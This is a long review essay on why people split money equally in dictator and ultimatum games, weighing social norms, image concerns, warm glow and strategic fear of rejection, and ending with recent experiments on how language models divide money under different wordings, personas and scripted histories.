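The same people then played one of several games. In the dictator game, 67 of them divided €16. Those who had waited longer gave more, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and not quite significant at the 5 percent level. The 10 percent who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the 10 percent who waited least, though each group had only seven people. The task is a crude measure, since most people obeyed completely and it can't distinguish among them. Even so, waiting time leaves most of the variation in giving unexplained.

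Rule-following might predict giving because altruists happen to be obedient. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this in a public-good game with ten rounds. They secretly sorted participants into groups of four by how obedient they were. By the last round, the more obedient groups contributed 64 percent of their money and the less obedient groups 29 percent. When the experimenters formed groups at random, obedience did not predict how much a person contributed. Altruists should contribute more in any group, so this counts against the idea that the rule-following task measures altruism. It also counts against a simple norm of contributing. The results fit a norm of contributing as long as others do, a condition that soon fails in mixed groups.

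Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran simplified versions of the task online as part of a study of 14,034 people. Between 55 and 70 percent followed the rule, and a version without traffic lights gave about the same result as the original. On average, participants gave up 48 percent of what they could have earned, compared with the 28 percent dictators typically give away. In one treatment, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, which raised obedience by only about 7 percentage points (from 55 to 61 percent, after rounding).

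Gächter and colleagues also asked people what they would do if various shares of other participants disapproved of breaking the rule. The share who would follow it rose from 35 percent when hardly anyone disapproved to 56 percent when nearly everyone did. Beliefs about what others do had a similar effect, so both kinds of norm seem to matter. About a fifth of people followed the rule whatever they heard about others.

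These experiments show that many people will pay to follow a pointless rule. Some dictators may plausibly follow a rule too, but nobody announces one in a standard dictator game. The dictator has to choose the rule herself, and she may choose equal division because she already thinks equality is good. Participants may also wait at the lights to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this and reply that responding to the experimenter's wishes is itself following a norm. If so, their measure includes some concern about how one appears to others, which is a different motive for giving.

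### Norms and preferences in the same test

Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, estimated the two motives together. They gave 399 people 45 choices between two divisions of money, 39 of them from the experiment by Bruhin and colleagues, and had another 199 people rate the options by Krupka and Weber's method. Without the ratings in the model, they estimated that the average person would give up about $0.52 to raise the payoff of someone worse off by $1. Including the ratings lowered the estimate to about $0.32. If the model is right, nearly two fifths of what looked like concern for the worse off was compliance with a norm.

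Carpenter and Robbett also sorted people into types. In the main condition, with 194 participants, about 52 percent were strong altruists, and including norms hardly changed their estimated concern for others. Another 42 percent looked like moderate altruists when the model left out the appropriateness ratings. With the ratings included, they cared about appropriateness and put no detectable weight on the payoff of someone worse off, although they would still make sacrifices for someone better off. The remaining 6 percent disliked being behind. If these estimates are correct, whether norms or preferences better explain allocation choices depends on the person.

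Adding the norm term improved the fit for the average person only slightly in the main condition, and one of two standard criteria for comparing models favoured leaving it out. Carpenter and Robbett also considered whether norms alone might explain people's choices, with people disagreeing about what the norm is. They simulated people who always choose the option they personally rated as more appropriate. These people would have put a weight of 0.98 on the payoff of someone worse off, compared with 0.34 for the real participants. This result refutes the view that only norms matter, but it does not refute Krupka and Weber's view that people weigh norms against money, because the simulated people had no interest in money.

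A larger study supports norms more strongly. Hargreaves Heap, Matakos and Weber (2022), in *Non-selfish behavior*, told 2,408 participants about a group whose members had earned different amounts in a quiz. Participants first chose the principle that should govern the group's incomes: minimize inequality, help the worst off, maximize the average, or reward ability. Later they chose one of four actual distributions, each designed to match one principle. They also earned a bonus for correctly guessing the most popular principle and the most popular distribution. The study used guesses about the most popular distribution to measure the norm.

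Only about 14 percent of people chose helping the worst off as their principle, but 50 percent chose the distribution that matched it, and 49 percent named that distribution as the norm. Among people who held any of the other three principles, 16 to 19 percent chose the distribution that matched their principle, less than the 25 percent expected from random choice. People's choices matched the norm they perceived much more often, at rates of 35 to 77 percent depending on which distribution they thought was the norm.

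The comparison somewhat favoured norms, however, because the norm question concerned the same four distributions as the choice, while the principles were general statements. The distributions for rewarding ability and for maximizing the average were identical except that the one maximizing the average gave the middle fifth of earners £10 more. Of those who wanted to reward ability, 42 percent chose the distribution that maximized the average, and the analysis counts all of them as departing from their principle. Participants may also have guessed that others would choose as they did, in which case their choices would explain the perceived norms rather than the reverse. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues ran a further experiment in which people named the norm before choosing, and the results favoured norms slightly more. This order rules out an effect of having just chosen, but people who already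 know what they want can still project it onto others.

The study also provides little evidence about equal splits, since none of the four distributions was equal. It mainly shows how far people's choices can depart from the principles they endorse.

### When the description changes

If norms depend on what an action is, they may also depend on what people call it. Capraro and colleagues review experiments that changed the wording but not the payoffs. In one game, a participant chooses between a division that gives three people equal payoffs and an unequal one with a larger total. More people choose the larger total when it is labeled "more generous", and more choose the equal division when it is labeled "more fair". In the ultimatum game, responders turn down offers more often when doing so is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than "reducing the proposer's payoff".

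Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists need language-based preferences, in which utility depends on how the options are described as well as on who gets what. A dictator might then value "sharing equally" more than "giving away $5", although both produce the same payoffs. In several of the experiments, wording also changed what people thought was morally right, so language may affect choices partly by suggesting which norm applies.

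A utility function that depends on descriptions can fit almost any set of choices, because each new label can have its own value. It makes predictions only if something other than the choices determines those values. Ratings like Krupka and Weber's could determine them. Capraro and colleagues also suggest borrowing from sentiment analysis, in which computers estimate how positive or negative a text is.

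### Whether the norm is a preference under another name

Participants' ratings might reflect what they would do themselves, or what they expect dictators to do, rather than a social norm. Krupka and Weber reply that nearly everyone rates the equal split as very appropriate while most dictators choose something else, so the ratings do not simply track behaviour. Dictators might also rate whatever suits them as appropriate. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found no effect of role, which is good evidence against self-serving answers.

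Another check used norms known to differ between countries. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), students born inside and outside the United States rated actions related to tipping and punctuality. Krupka and Weber report, from an earlier version of this work, that foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match Americans than when they had to match people from their own country. This would be hard to explain if the students were reporting their own tastes.

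The norm may exist because people have the preference. If most people dislike inequality, they may come to agree that equal splits are appropriate, and each can then predict the others' ratings. The ratings would be accurate and would predict giving, but inequity aversion would cause both. This explains the equal split better than it explains the taking experiments, because a dislike of unequal payoffs gives raters no reason to judge the same division less harshly when a worse one is available.

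The other objection is that a norm term is one more part of a utility function. Krupka and Weber agree in the sense that people in their model maximize utility. Within a single dictator game, each action leads to exactly one pair of payoffs, so V + γN can be written as a utility function over payoffs alone. A norm can be distinguished from a taste for equality only when the ratings change and the payoffs stay the same.

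Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that economists should not treat following a norm as another preference. In their view, people often follow a norm because they have no clear preference or do not trust their own judgement, which self-interest may distort. In the follow-up experiment, people who were less confident in their chosen principle were less likely to act on it. They argue that calling norm-following of this kind a preference for conformity means assuming a preference for not acting on one's preferences. This argument depends on a narrow idea of preference, since someone can coherently want to do what others expect of her. Their better argument is that a theory which can always add another preference cannot be wrong, but it does not apply to Krupka and Weber, who measure the norm before they predict the choice.

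Even a correct norm model leaves open why people comply. Krupka and Weber say people follow norms both because others reward or punish them and because of how it feels to obey or break a norm. In one experiment they re-analysed, the dictator could leave with $10 before the game began, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Raters scored the acceptability of leaving at −0.07 on average, compared with −0.80 for keeping the same $10 in the standard game. The ratings correctly predict that many dictators will leave, but they do not explain why leaving is so much more acceptable, though one possible reason is that nobody finds out.

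## The view that equal splits serve reputation, self-image or strategy

If people split equally mainly to get an offer accepted or to protect their reputation or self-image, they should give less when an experimenter removes these benefits. They often do, though the size of the drop varies a lot between experiments.

### Fear of rejection

A wholly selfish proposer can have good reason to offer half. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, describe her as choosing the offer X that maximizes

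u(M − X) · F(X),

where M is the sum, u is her utility from the money she keeps, and F(X) is the probability she assigns to the responder accepting X. Suppose M is $10 and she values money in proportion to its amount. She thinks the chance of acceptance rises evenly from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of $5. An offer of $3 then has a 60 percent chance of earning her $7, which is worth $4.20 on average. An offer of $4 is worth $4.80, and an offer of $5 is worth $5. She splits equally without caring about the responder at all.

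The dictator game has no veto, so comparing it with the ultimatum game should show how much the veto affects offers. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) found that offers in the two games differed significantly when players received real money. They concluded that fairness alone cannot explain the offers. Doubling the sum to be divided did not change the results. Researchers have since made the same comparison with language models.

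If experimenters randomly assign people to the dictator or ultimatum game, the average ultimatum offer minus the average dictator gift gives the average effect of the veto. Engel's average dictator gift of 28 percent and the usual ultimatum offer of 40 percent imply an effect of 12 percentage points. Fehr and Charness put the typical dictator gift at about 20 percent, which would make the effect about 20 points. Both estimates are rough because the averages come from different experiments.

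Attributing this difference to fear of rejection also assumes that the veto changes only the risk of losing the money. But a responder who can refuse may also seem to have a better claim to a share, in which case the veto also changes the norm for dividing the money.

Subtracting the average dictator gift from the average proposer offer also doesn't divide an offer into a fair part and a strategic part. Suppose half of the players always give half, while the others give nothing as dictators and offer a third as proposers. The averages are 25 percent and about 42 percent, a difference of about 17 points. The fair-minded players have the same strategic reason as the others to offer a third, but it doesn't affect the difference because they would have offered half anyway. The averages would also be the same if every player gave 25 percent as a dictator and offered 42 percent as a proposer, so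 they cannot show how many people are acting strategically.

Despite these limits, comparing ultimatum and dictator games can still be informative. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, ran both games with children aged 7 to 18. Younger children made smaller ultimatum offers, and most of the change with age seemed to come from preferences for fairness rather than bargaining ability.

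In the impunity game, the responder can still reject an unequal division, but only she loses money by doing so. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick 1998) describes an experiment in which proposers chose between an equal division of $4 and an unequal one. In the last five of ten rounds, 30 percent of ultimatum games ended with the responder accepting an unequal division, compared with 100 percent of impunity games.

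The proposers' fairness may not have been purely strategic, although this result looks like strong evidence that it was. The unequal options still left responders with a quarter of the money on average. Bolton and colleagues ran new dictator games and found that people decide how much to give over a whole session rather than game by game. Proposers in the impunity game may therefore have felt they were already giving enough.

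### Wanting to look fair

Fear of rejection cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, but a concern for what others think might. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, start from a problem with theories of fairness. If the dislike of inequality is smooth, nobody who values extra money should give exactly half. For example, let the sum be 1 and the gift x, and suppose a dictator's utility is

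1 − x − t(x − 1/2)²,

where t is the importance she places on fairness. If t is above 1, her best gift is 1/2 − 1/(2t). She gives 0.4 if t is 5 and 0.49 if t is 50, but she never gives half. The Fehr–Schmidt model produces exact equal splits only because its utility has a kink at equality, which Andreoni and Bernheim regard as an awkward assumption.

They assume instead that people care about fairness to different degrees and also like others to think that they care. Utility becomes

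U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − 1/2),

where F rises with the dictator's money and with her image m, and G is highest at an equal split. The audience cannot observe t, so it has to infer t from the gift, and m reflects what it infers.

Below half, a larger gift reduces inequality, so it lowers a fair-minded dictator's utility less than a selfish one's. Fair-minded dictators can therefore distinguish themselves by giving more. Above half, a larger gift increases inequality and lowers their utility more than a selfish dictator's, so it no longer signals fairness. If some people are fair-minded enough, they all give exactly half. Nobody gives slightly less, because that would save very little money and make them look less fair than everyone who gave half. If people wanted to look altruistic instead, an equal split would have no special status and some would give more than half.

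In this model, stronger image concerns lead more people to split equally. This explains why dictators give exactly half when their own taste for fairness would have led them to give less. But the model works only if some people care about fairness for its own sake, since an equal split would otherwise signal nothing.

To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim designed a dictator game in which a random device sets the gift with probability p. The recipient cannot tell whether a gift came from the device or the dictator, so a dictator who picks the device's low gift can make it look like chance. The model predicts that as p rises, more dictators will choose that gift and fewer will split equally.

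In the experiment, 59 pairs of students divided $20. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each pair had received. When the device intervened, it was equally likely to favour either player. Its low gift was $0 for 30 pairs and $1 for the other 29. Each dictator made choices for values of p from 0 to 0.75, and chose only when she knew her choice would count.

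In the $1 group, 69 percent of dictators split equally when the device never intervened, and one person (3 percent) gave $1. With p at 0.75, only 34 percent split equally and 48 percent gave $1. In the $0 group, nobody gave $1 at any value of p. The shift to $1 is very good evidence of image concern, because it is hard to see why so many people would want a stranger to have exactly $1 except to disguise their own choice. A preference over final payoffs would not predict the shift, because the dictator faced the same divisions at every p.

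The dictators also knew that their own choice had determined the outcome. In *What's Behind Image?*, a 2021 study with a similar design, givers chose while there was still a 50 percent chance that their choice would not count, so they could tell themselves that they might not control the result.

The 34 percent who still split equally are harder to interpret. The device never gave $10, so a dictator who gave that amount got full credit for it. Some may have cared about fairness and others about the credit.

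### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In most dictator games, the recipient does not know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that dictators might worry about looking greedy to the experimenter, or about losing invitations to later experiments. (A language model that recognizes a test raises a similar problem.)

They therefore designed a "double-blind" game in which nobody could trace a gift to its giver. In each session, 12 dictators received an envelope with ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two received an envelope with only slips. Each dictator privately removed ten pieces of paper and left ten for the recipient. All the returned envelopes felt equally thick, and an envelope without money might have come from someone who never had any. Two thirds of the 36 dictators with money gave nothing, and only two gave half. In Forsythe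 and colleagues' $10 game, 21 percent gave nothing and 20 percent gave half.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in such games mostly reflects people's expectations about how others will react, rather than a private preference for equity. Their other results make this less clear, because giving also fell a long way in a version where the experimenter could see every choice but dictators had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions presented the division as a sale. Giving in that version did not differ significantly from giving in the double-blind one at the 5 percent level. Dictators who have earned their role may feel entitled to the money, which would be an effect of norms.

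Bolton and colleagues ran their own anonymous version of the dictator game, in which dictators left their gifts in unmarked boxes, and found that anonymity did not reduce giving. If anything, dictators gave slightly more than in the ordinary version, where about 56 percent gave nothing. Bolton and colleagues suggest that differences in the instructions explain why results differ between experiments better than the experimenter's ability to see the choices does.

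Removing anonymity altogether seems to have a clearer effect. Andreoni and Bernheim cite an experiment by Bohnet and Frey in which a third of anonymous dictators kept everything, but none did when dictators and recipients could identify each other.

### Choosing not to know

If people give to protect their opinion of themselves, they might prefer not to learn what their choices do to others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007, *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*) tested this with a choice between option A, which paid the dictator $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In one version, the recipient got $1 from A and $5 from B. In the other, the recipient's amounts were reversed. When dictators knew they were in the first version, 74 percent chose B. Another group did not know which version they were in but could find out by clicking a button. In this group, 44 percent did not click, and only 37 percent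 of those in the first version chose B.

Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 for herself and $1 for the other person should click to see the information, because it is free and may change her decision. Kuang and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others.

Some dictators may have left the recipient's payoffs hidden because clicking takes effort and delays payment. In Larson and Capra (2009), *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, dictators instead opened one of two folders, one marked as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, in a double-blind procedure. The share choosing B fell from 78 percent with full information to 22 percent without it. The experiment had only 27 dictators, but it suggests that the original result did not depend on the button or on the experimenter's presence.

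Later studies confirm that people avoid such information but find a smaller effect on generosity. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided the information. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 37 in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies. In one experiment, that share fell sharply when people had to actively choose whether to know. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants and with donations, found no effect.

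It is also unclear how much of this avoidance comes from concern for image. In the original experiment, 44 percent of dictators avoided the information. When dictators were informed, 26 percent chose the selfish option, and people like them have no use for the information. Exley and Kessler (2023) explain why the 18-point difference does not measure image concern. It is too low if selfish people avoid the information partly to protect their image, and too high if unselfish people avoid it because they are lazy, inattentive or confused.

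In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler added control conditions in which image could play no role but little else changed. In an earlier version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, 66 to 81 percent of the information avoidance remained in these conditions. In the published version, with 6,421 participants, they also found that image matters much less than one might have expected. Information avoidance is therefore weaker evidence for image concerns than it first appears.

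### Paying to leave

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators pay to leave the game before the recipient heard about it. Andreoni and Bernheim report that many did so in this experiment and in a similar one by Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson.

Suppose a dictator with $10 can leave with $9, in which case the recipient gets nothing. If she stays, she can keep all $10, or keep $9 and give $1. A selfish person should stay and keep $10. An altruist or someone who dislikes inequality should prefer staying and giving $1 to leaving with the same $9, so none of these people has a reason to leave. Someone who wants the recipient to think well of her does have a reason, because leaving lets her avoid both making a larger gift and looking mean.

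A dictator might also leave because she does not want to disappoint someone who is expecting money. That motive depends on the recipient's beliefs too, but it is concern for the recipient rather than for her own image. An observer cannot tell from her choice to leave which motive she had.

Experiments that require everyone to play include both willing and reluctant givers. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, studied what happens when people can choose whether to enter a situation that calls for sharing. According to *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, a 2024 study of image and giving, many people opt out of dictator games when they can, and giving falls significantly, although an experiment with a trust game found otherwise. The share of equal splits in a compulsory game may therefore overstate how many people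 would seek out a chance to share.

### Warm glow and crowding out

Some people may give because they enjoy giving, a motive economists call warm glow. A pure altruist cares about how much the recipient ends up with, whoever provides it, whereas a warm-glow giver cares about the size of her own gift. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2012), in *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving*, write the pure altruist's utility as U(x, Y) and the warm-glow giver's as U(x, y), where x is the giver's remaining money, y her gift, and Y the total that all givers provide. An impure altruist has both motives, so her utility is U(x, Y, y).

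In an ordinary dictator game nobody else gives anything, so the total given equals the dictator's own gift. The dictator's choices therefore cannot be used to tell whether the motive is concern for the total (pure altruism), for one's own giving (warm glow) or for both. Deb and colleagues point out that the utility Andreoni and Miller called altruistic would usually count as warm glow in research on charity.

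The motives can lead to different gifts when a third party provides part of the recipient's gain. The table shows the gifts of three people who each start with 10 units and would all split equally in an ordinary dictator game.

| Giver's utility | Recipient has nothing | Third party adds 4 units | Third party takes 4 units from the giver and passes them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism: ln x + ln Y | 5 | 3 | 1 |
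| Impure altruism: ln x + ½ ln Y + ½ ln y | 5 | 4.32 | 2.45 |
| Warm glow: ln x + ln y | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the 4 units come from the giver, the pure altruist reduces her own gift by 4, so the recipient still ends up with 5 (complete crowding out). The warm-glow giver has less money to divide, so she reduces her gift by only 2, and the recipient ends up with 7.

Incomplete crowding out is evidence against pure altruism, but it does not show that anyone enjoys giving. Someone whose rule is to give away half of what she has would also give 5, 5 and 3.

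James Andreoni developed the theory of impure altruism around 1990. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) tested it by measuring crowding out when others gave a little and when they gave a lot. Crowding out was weaker when others gave a lot, as impure altruism predicts, but warm glow was weak overall and altruism explained most of the giving. This counts against the claim that most generosity serves the giver, at least when the recipient is a charity rather than another player in a laboratory.

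Deb and colleagues instead used revealed preference tests. Participants divided tokens between themselves and a small local charity at various prices, after seeing what earlier participants had done. After adjustments for how easy each test was to pass, pure altruism fitted the choices of 58 percent of participants, warm glow 50 percent and impure altruism 72 percent. Models in which people compare their donations or their remaining money with other people's fitted 80 and 81 percent. A wish to compare well with others would explain this, but people may also have used the earlier gifts to judge how much they ought to give.

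### Whether anyone is still watching

The main reply is that people still give when they have nothing obvious to gain. Fehr and Charness argue that anonymous, one-shot games rule out future benefits and concern for reputation. Even in Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game, a third of dictators gave something. Fehr and Charness also cite experiments in which people gave up money for social reasons at stakes of up to $10,000, so a desire to look good would sometimes have to be very strong to explain their choices.

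Defenders of the image view can answer that the giver still observes herself. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review theories in which people make choices that protect their beliefs about their own traits and values. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, a 2024 study, describes the idea as if a person had two selves, one of whom later remembers the choice imperfectly. On this account, a generous choice gives the person a reason to think well of herself later.

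No degree of anonymity can rule out a concern for self-image, so this explanation is hard to refute. It is also compatible with real concern for others, since someone who wants to be a caring person may well be one. It competes with altruism only if it predicts different choices, for example that people will give less when they have a good excuse. Larson and Capra's double-blind result fits that prediction, but Exley and Kessler's controls suggest that laziness, confusion and other causes unrelated to image account for most of the avoidance in such experiments.

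## The view that language models reproduce patterns of fair splitting

A language model learns by predicting text, which includes many descriptions of people sharing things fairly, as well as papers about the dictator game. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people like, and people tend to dislike an answer that keeps all the money. On this view, a model splits the money equally because of what it has learned or because of hints in the prompt, rather than out of concern for the recipient.

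If this view is right, the split should change when the task is described differently, even if everyone's payoffs stay the same, and it should follow what the model has seen others do. Both effects appear in recent experiments, though their size varies greatly between models.

### Whether a model wants the money

Inferring preferences from these games requires assuming that the dictator would rather have more money than less. A person who gives away $5 could have spent it, so something mattered to her more than the $5. A language model has no bank account, and the dollars in the prompt are usually imaginary. If keeping them is worth nothing to the model, giving them away is no sacrifice. The same problem weakens tests of revealed preference, which can rule out a pattern of choices only if the chooser prefers more to less.

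A lack of self-interest would not make an equal split look like altruism, though. Suppose an agent's utility is wx + vy, where x is its own payoff, y is the recipient's, and w and v are the weights on each. If w is zero and v is positive, the agent should give away all ten units, so an equal split would instead suggest a dislike of inequality or a rule of giving half. The dislike could be very weak. A Fehr–Schmidt agent that values its own money splits equally only if β is above 1/2, but one that doesn't will split equally at any β above zero.

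Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich proposed a remedy in a 2023 preprint, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Before the dictator game, they gave several OpenAI models a task that affected nobody else, in which the model picked its own payoff from a range. The payoffs were tokens, the units customers pay for when they use such models. If a model usually picks the largest payoff when only its own is at stake, a later gift at least departs from that behaviour. Only the most advanced model usually picked the largest payoff, and it was also the most generous in the dictator game. It gave other AI agents about as much as people give each other, but gave the experimenter or a charity much less.

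Those models are very old, but the method is still useful because it screens out models that ignore payoffs or pick them at random. It can't show that tokens are of any use to a model. The largest number is the obvious answer when someone asks how much you would like, and a model could have learned that answer from text, just as it learned to share.

### Splits that change with the description

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a variant of the dictator game. Player B can reject Player A's offer, but Player A then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish Player A should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered very little.

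Some models' offers depended heavily on the role the prompt gave them. The table shows estimated offers as a percentage of the pot for prompts that did not ask for a justification.

| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A, third-person description | Plays Player A, first-person description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
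| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |

The payoffs are the same in every column. If Llama 4 Scout had a fixed concern for Player B, one might expect its advice to reflect that concern too, although a good adviser may put the client's interests first. Putting the client first would not explain why Mistral Small 3.1 offers 44 percent under one description of Player A's role and 16 percent under another.

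Models often justified their offers with reasoning that fits the ultimatum game, not the game they were playing. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by noting that responders commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 defended offering almost nothing by betting that the other player would accept something over nothing. In the game they were playing, however, a rejection would have given them the whole pot. Their explanations look like recalled textbook material, and Cook and colleagues found other signs that models knew the research literature.

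They also gave the models personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary or an accountant. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but less than 6 percent for the other models. Those models' stated reasons for a near-equal split tended to suit the persona. The accountant's reasons, for example, appealed to professional values. This suggests that the stated reasons had little effect on the split.

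Cook and colleagues then estimated Fehr–Schmidt parameters. They assumed that the probability that a model offers a share p of the pot is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where v(p) is the Fehr–Schmidt utility of the offer and λ is the amount of random noise. They swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β and report logarithms. After conversion, β, which measures aversion to being ahead, is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. The human average in dictator games is about 0.39. Someone with a β above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead.

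But the exact sizes of α and β mean little, because the predicted choices depend only on the slopes of utility below and above half, 2β − 1 and 1 + 2α, divided by λ. An agent with β = 1.5, α = 2 and λ = 0.3 makes each offer with the same probability as one with β = 0.75, α = 0.125 and λ = 0.075. The data do show that β is above 1/2 for the eight models, but this only restates their tendency to split equally. Cook and colleagues themselves note that the Fehr–Schmidt model is flexible enough to rationalize essentially any behaviour in this game.

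Cook and colleagues' best evidence against a fixed preference comes from disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader receives the full $100,000. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game. The trader earns the most by offering no discount, and both Llama 4 models offered none. Other models' offers also moved towards zero, generally more when the disguise made the other party more anonymous or the idea of dividing something more abstract. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by making them less likely to draw on the literature on such games. Cook and colleagues could also shift offers by altering the models' internal activations.

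A generous person might also refuse the discount, since an institutional buyer is not obviously in need and the trader has received no windfall to share. In Hoffman and colleagues' dictator games, people also gave much less when they had earned their role and the division looked like a sale. The disguise shows that these models split equally only when they recognize an occasion for sharing, but that is also true of many people.

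In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, placed before the user's message). Most models split equally most often. A Gemini model was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so no ranking of payoffs can explain the difference.

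Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect, but a longer one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made four of the eight models markedly more generous. When models departed from an equal split, they usually gave more than half, and only a small Qwen model tended to keep more. Some of the erratic results may be measurement errors, because each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers. A Claude model and a DeepSeek model still gave about half when the amount or unit changed. Einwiller and colleagues say that models might lack self-interest or use fairness as a safe answer, among other possible explanations, which they think are difficult to separate.

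In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) studied what leads models to give in dictator games. Ma (2024) reported in the preprint that behaviour varied substantially with the model and the wording of the prompt, but in no clear pattern.

### What models report about themselves

If a model's generosity came from a stable concern for others, one might expect its description of itself to match its choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, began with a pilot in which every model always chose a balanced option over a selfish one and a generous one.

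Andric then removed the middle option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios, three times each. In one, a friend has $100 and can keep it all or donate it all. In another, the choice is between keeping $10 and splitting it equally. On average, the models picked the option that helped others 65.6 percent of the time, ranging from 48 to 85 percent. Models that had looked identical in the pilot differed a lot.

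The same models rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, averaging 5.65 out of 7. Andric rescales this to 77.5 percent, compares it with the 65.6 percent, and concludes that models overestimate their own altruism. This comparison is doubtful because a self-rating is not a prediction of how often a model will choose the generous option in these 17 scenarios. The correlation between self-ratings and altruistic choices is more informative, but it was only 0.36, and with 24 models this could be chance. The scenarios also asked for advice to a friend, so the models were recommending generosity rather than practising it.

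### A constant split that depends on history

Andric's pilot shows that a uniform choice can hide differences between models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a much larger experiment with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, and found that a uniform choice can also hide what a single model's choice depends on.

Chen placed eight agents in a small society and sorted them into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent could see a log of what it had given and received. After the ten rounds, each agent made a series of one-off allocations, for example between two agents it knew or two strangers with group labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the recipient from its own group minus the points it gave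 to the other recipient.

In one version of the task, the agent could only divide points between the two others and was told in the prompt that it would receive nothing either way. In the other version, it could also keep points for itself. Without any history of play, a bare group label produced 6.2 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1 mini when it could not keep points, but only 1.8 when it could. All twelve models with a strong label effect showed a similar drop. Seeing ten rounds of play had a larger effect when the agent could keep points. In GPT-4.1 mini, it added 3.8 points of favouritism in that version and 0.4 in the other.

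Small changes to the prompt affected the splits here too. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, although the payoffs stayed the same.

The costly task also provides some evidence on whether models want points. Agents with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, so they did not treat their own points as worthless. After ten rounds of play, all except GPT-6 Astra and the small GPT-4.1 nano kept at most 2.8. Chen attributes this drop to the history conveying a norm of generosity, where a norm is a regularity in what others do.

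Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones to find out what the models were responding to. The table shows the resulting favouritism for four of the models in the costly task with the group labels hidden. A negative number means the agent favoured the other group's candidate.

| Scripted history | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
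| Everyone splits equally | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The agent's group favours the other group | −9.0 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Each group favours itself, but the agent's own candidate was stingy to it and the other candidate generous | −8.9 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 |
| Groups favour themselves, only the agent's own past choices shown | 6.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Groups favour themselves, only others' choices shown | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

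In all eighteen models, favouritism was close to zero (at most 1.6 points) after an equal history and negative after a history in which the agent's group had favoured the other side. Neither a built-in loyalty to one's own group nor simple repetition of textbook findings about group bias would produce this reversal.

In societies with real histories, GPT-6 Astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies. These splits were between two other agents, so they are evidence of impartiality rather than generosity. But when the script showed groups favouring themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points, which suggests that it does not follow a fixed rule of splitting evenly.

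The real histories could not have revealed this, because societies of Astra agents hardly ever produced an unequal split. Suppose every agent in a society opens with an equal split and then copies what the others have done. Every round will be equal, just as it would be if the agents followed an unconditional rule of equal division. The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent in such societies, however many rounds or societies are observed. They make different predictions only when someone writes a history that the agents would not have produced themselves. The same problem affects ordinary dictator experiments with language models, where a model that always gives half has usually seen no one do anything else.

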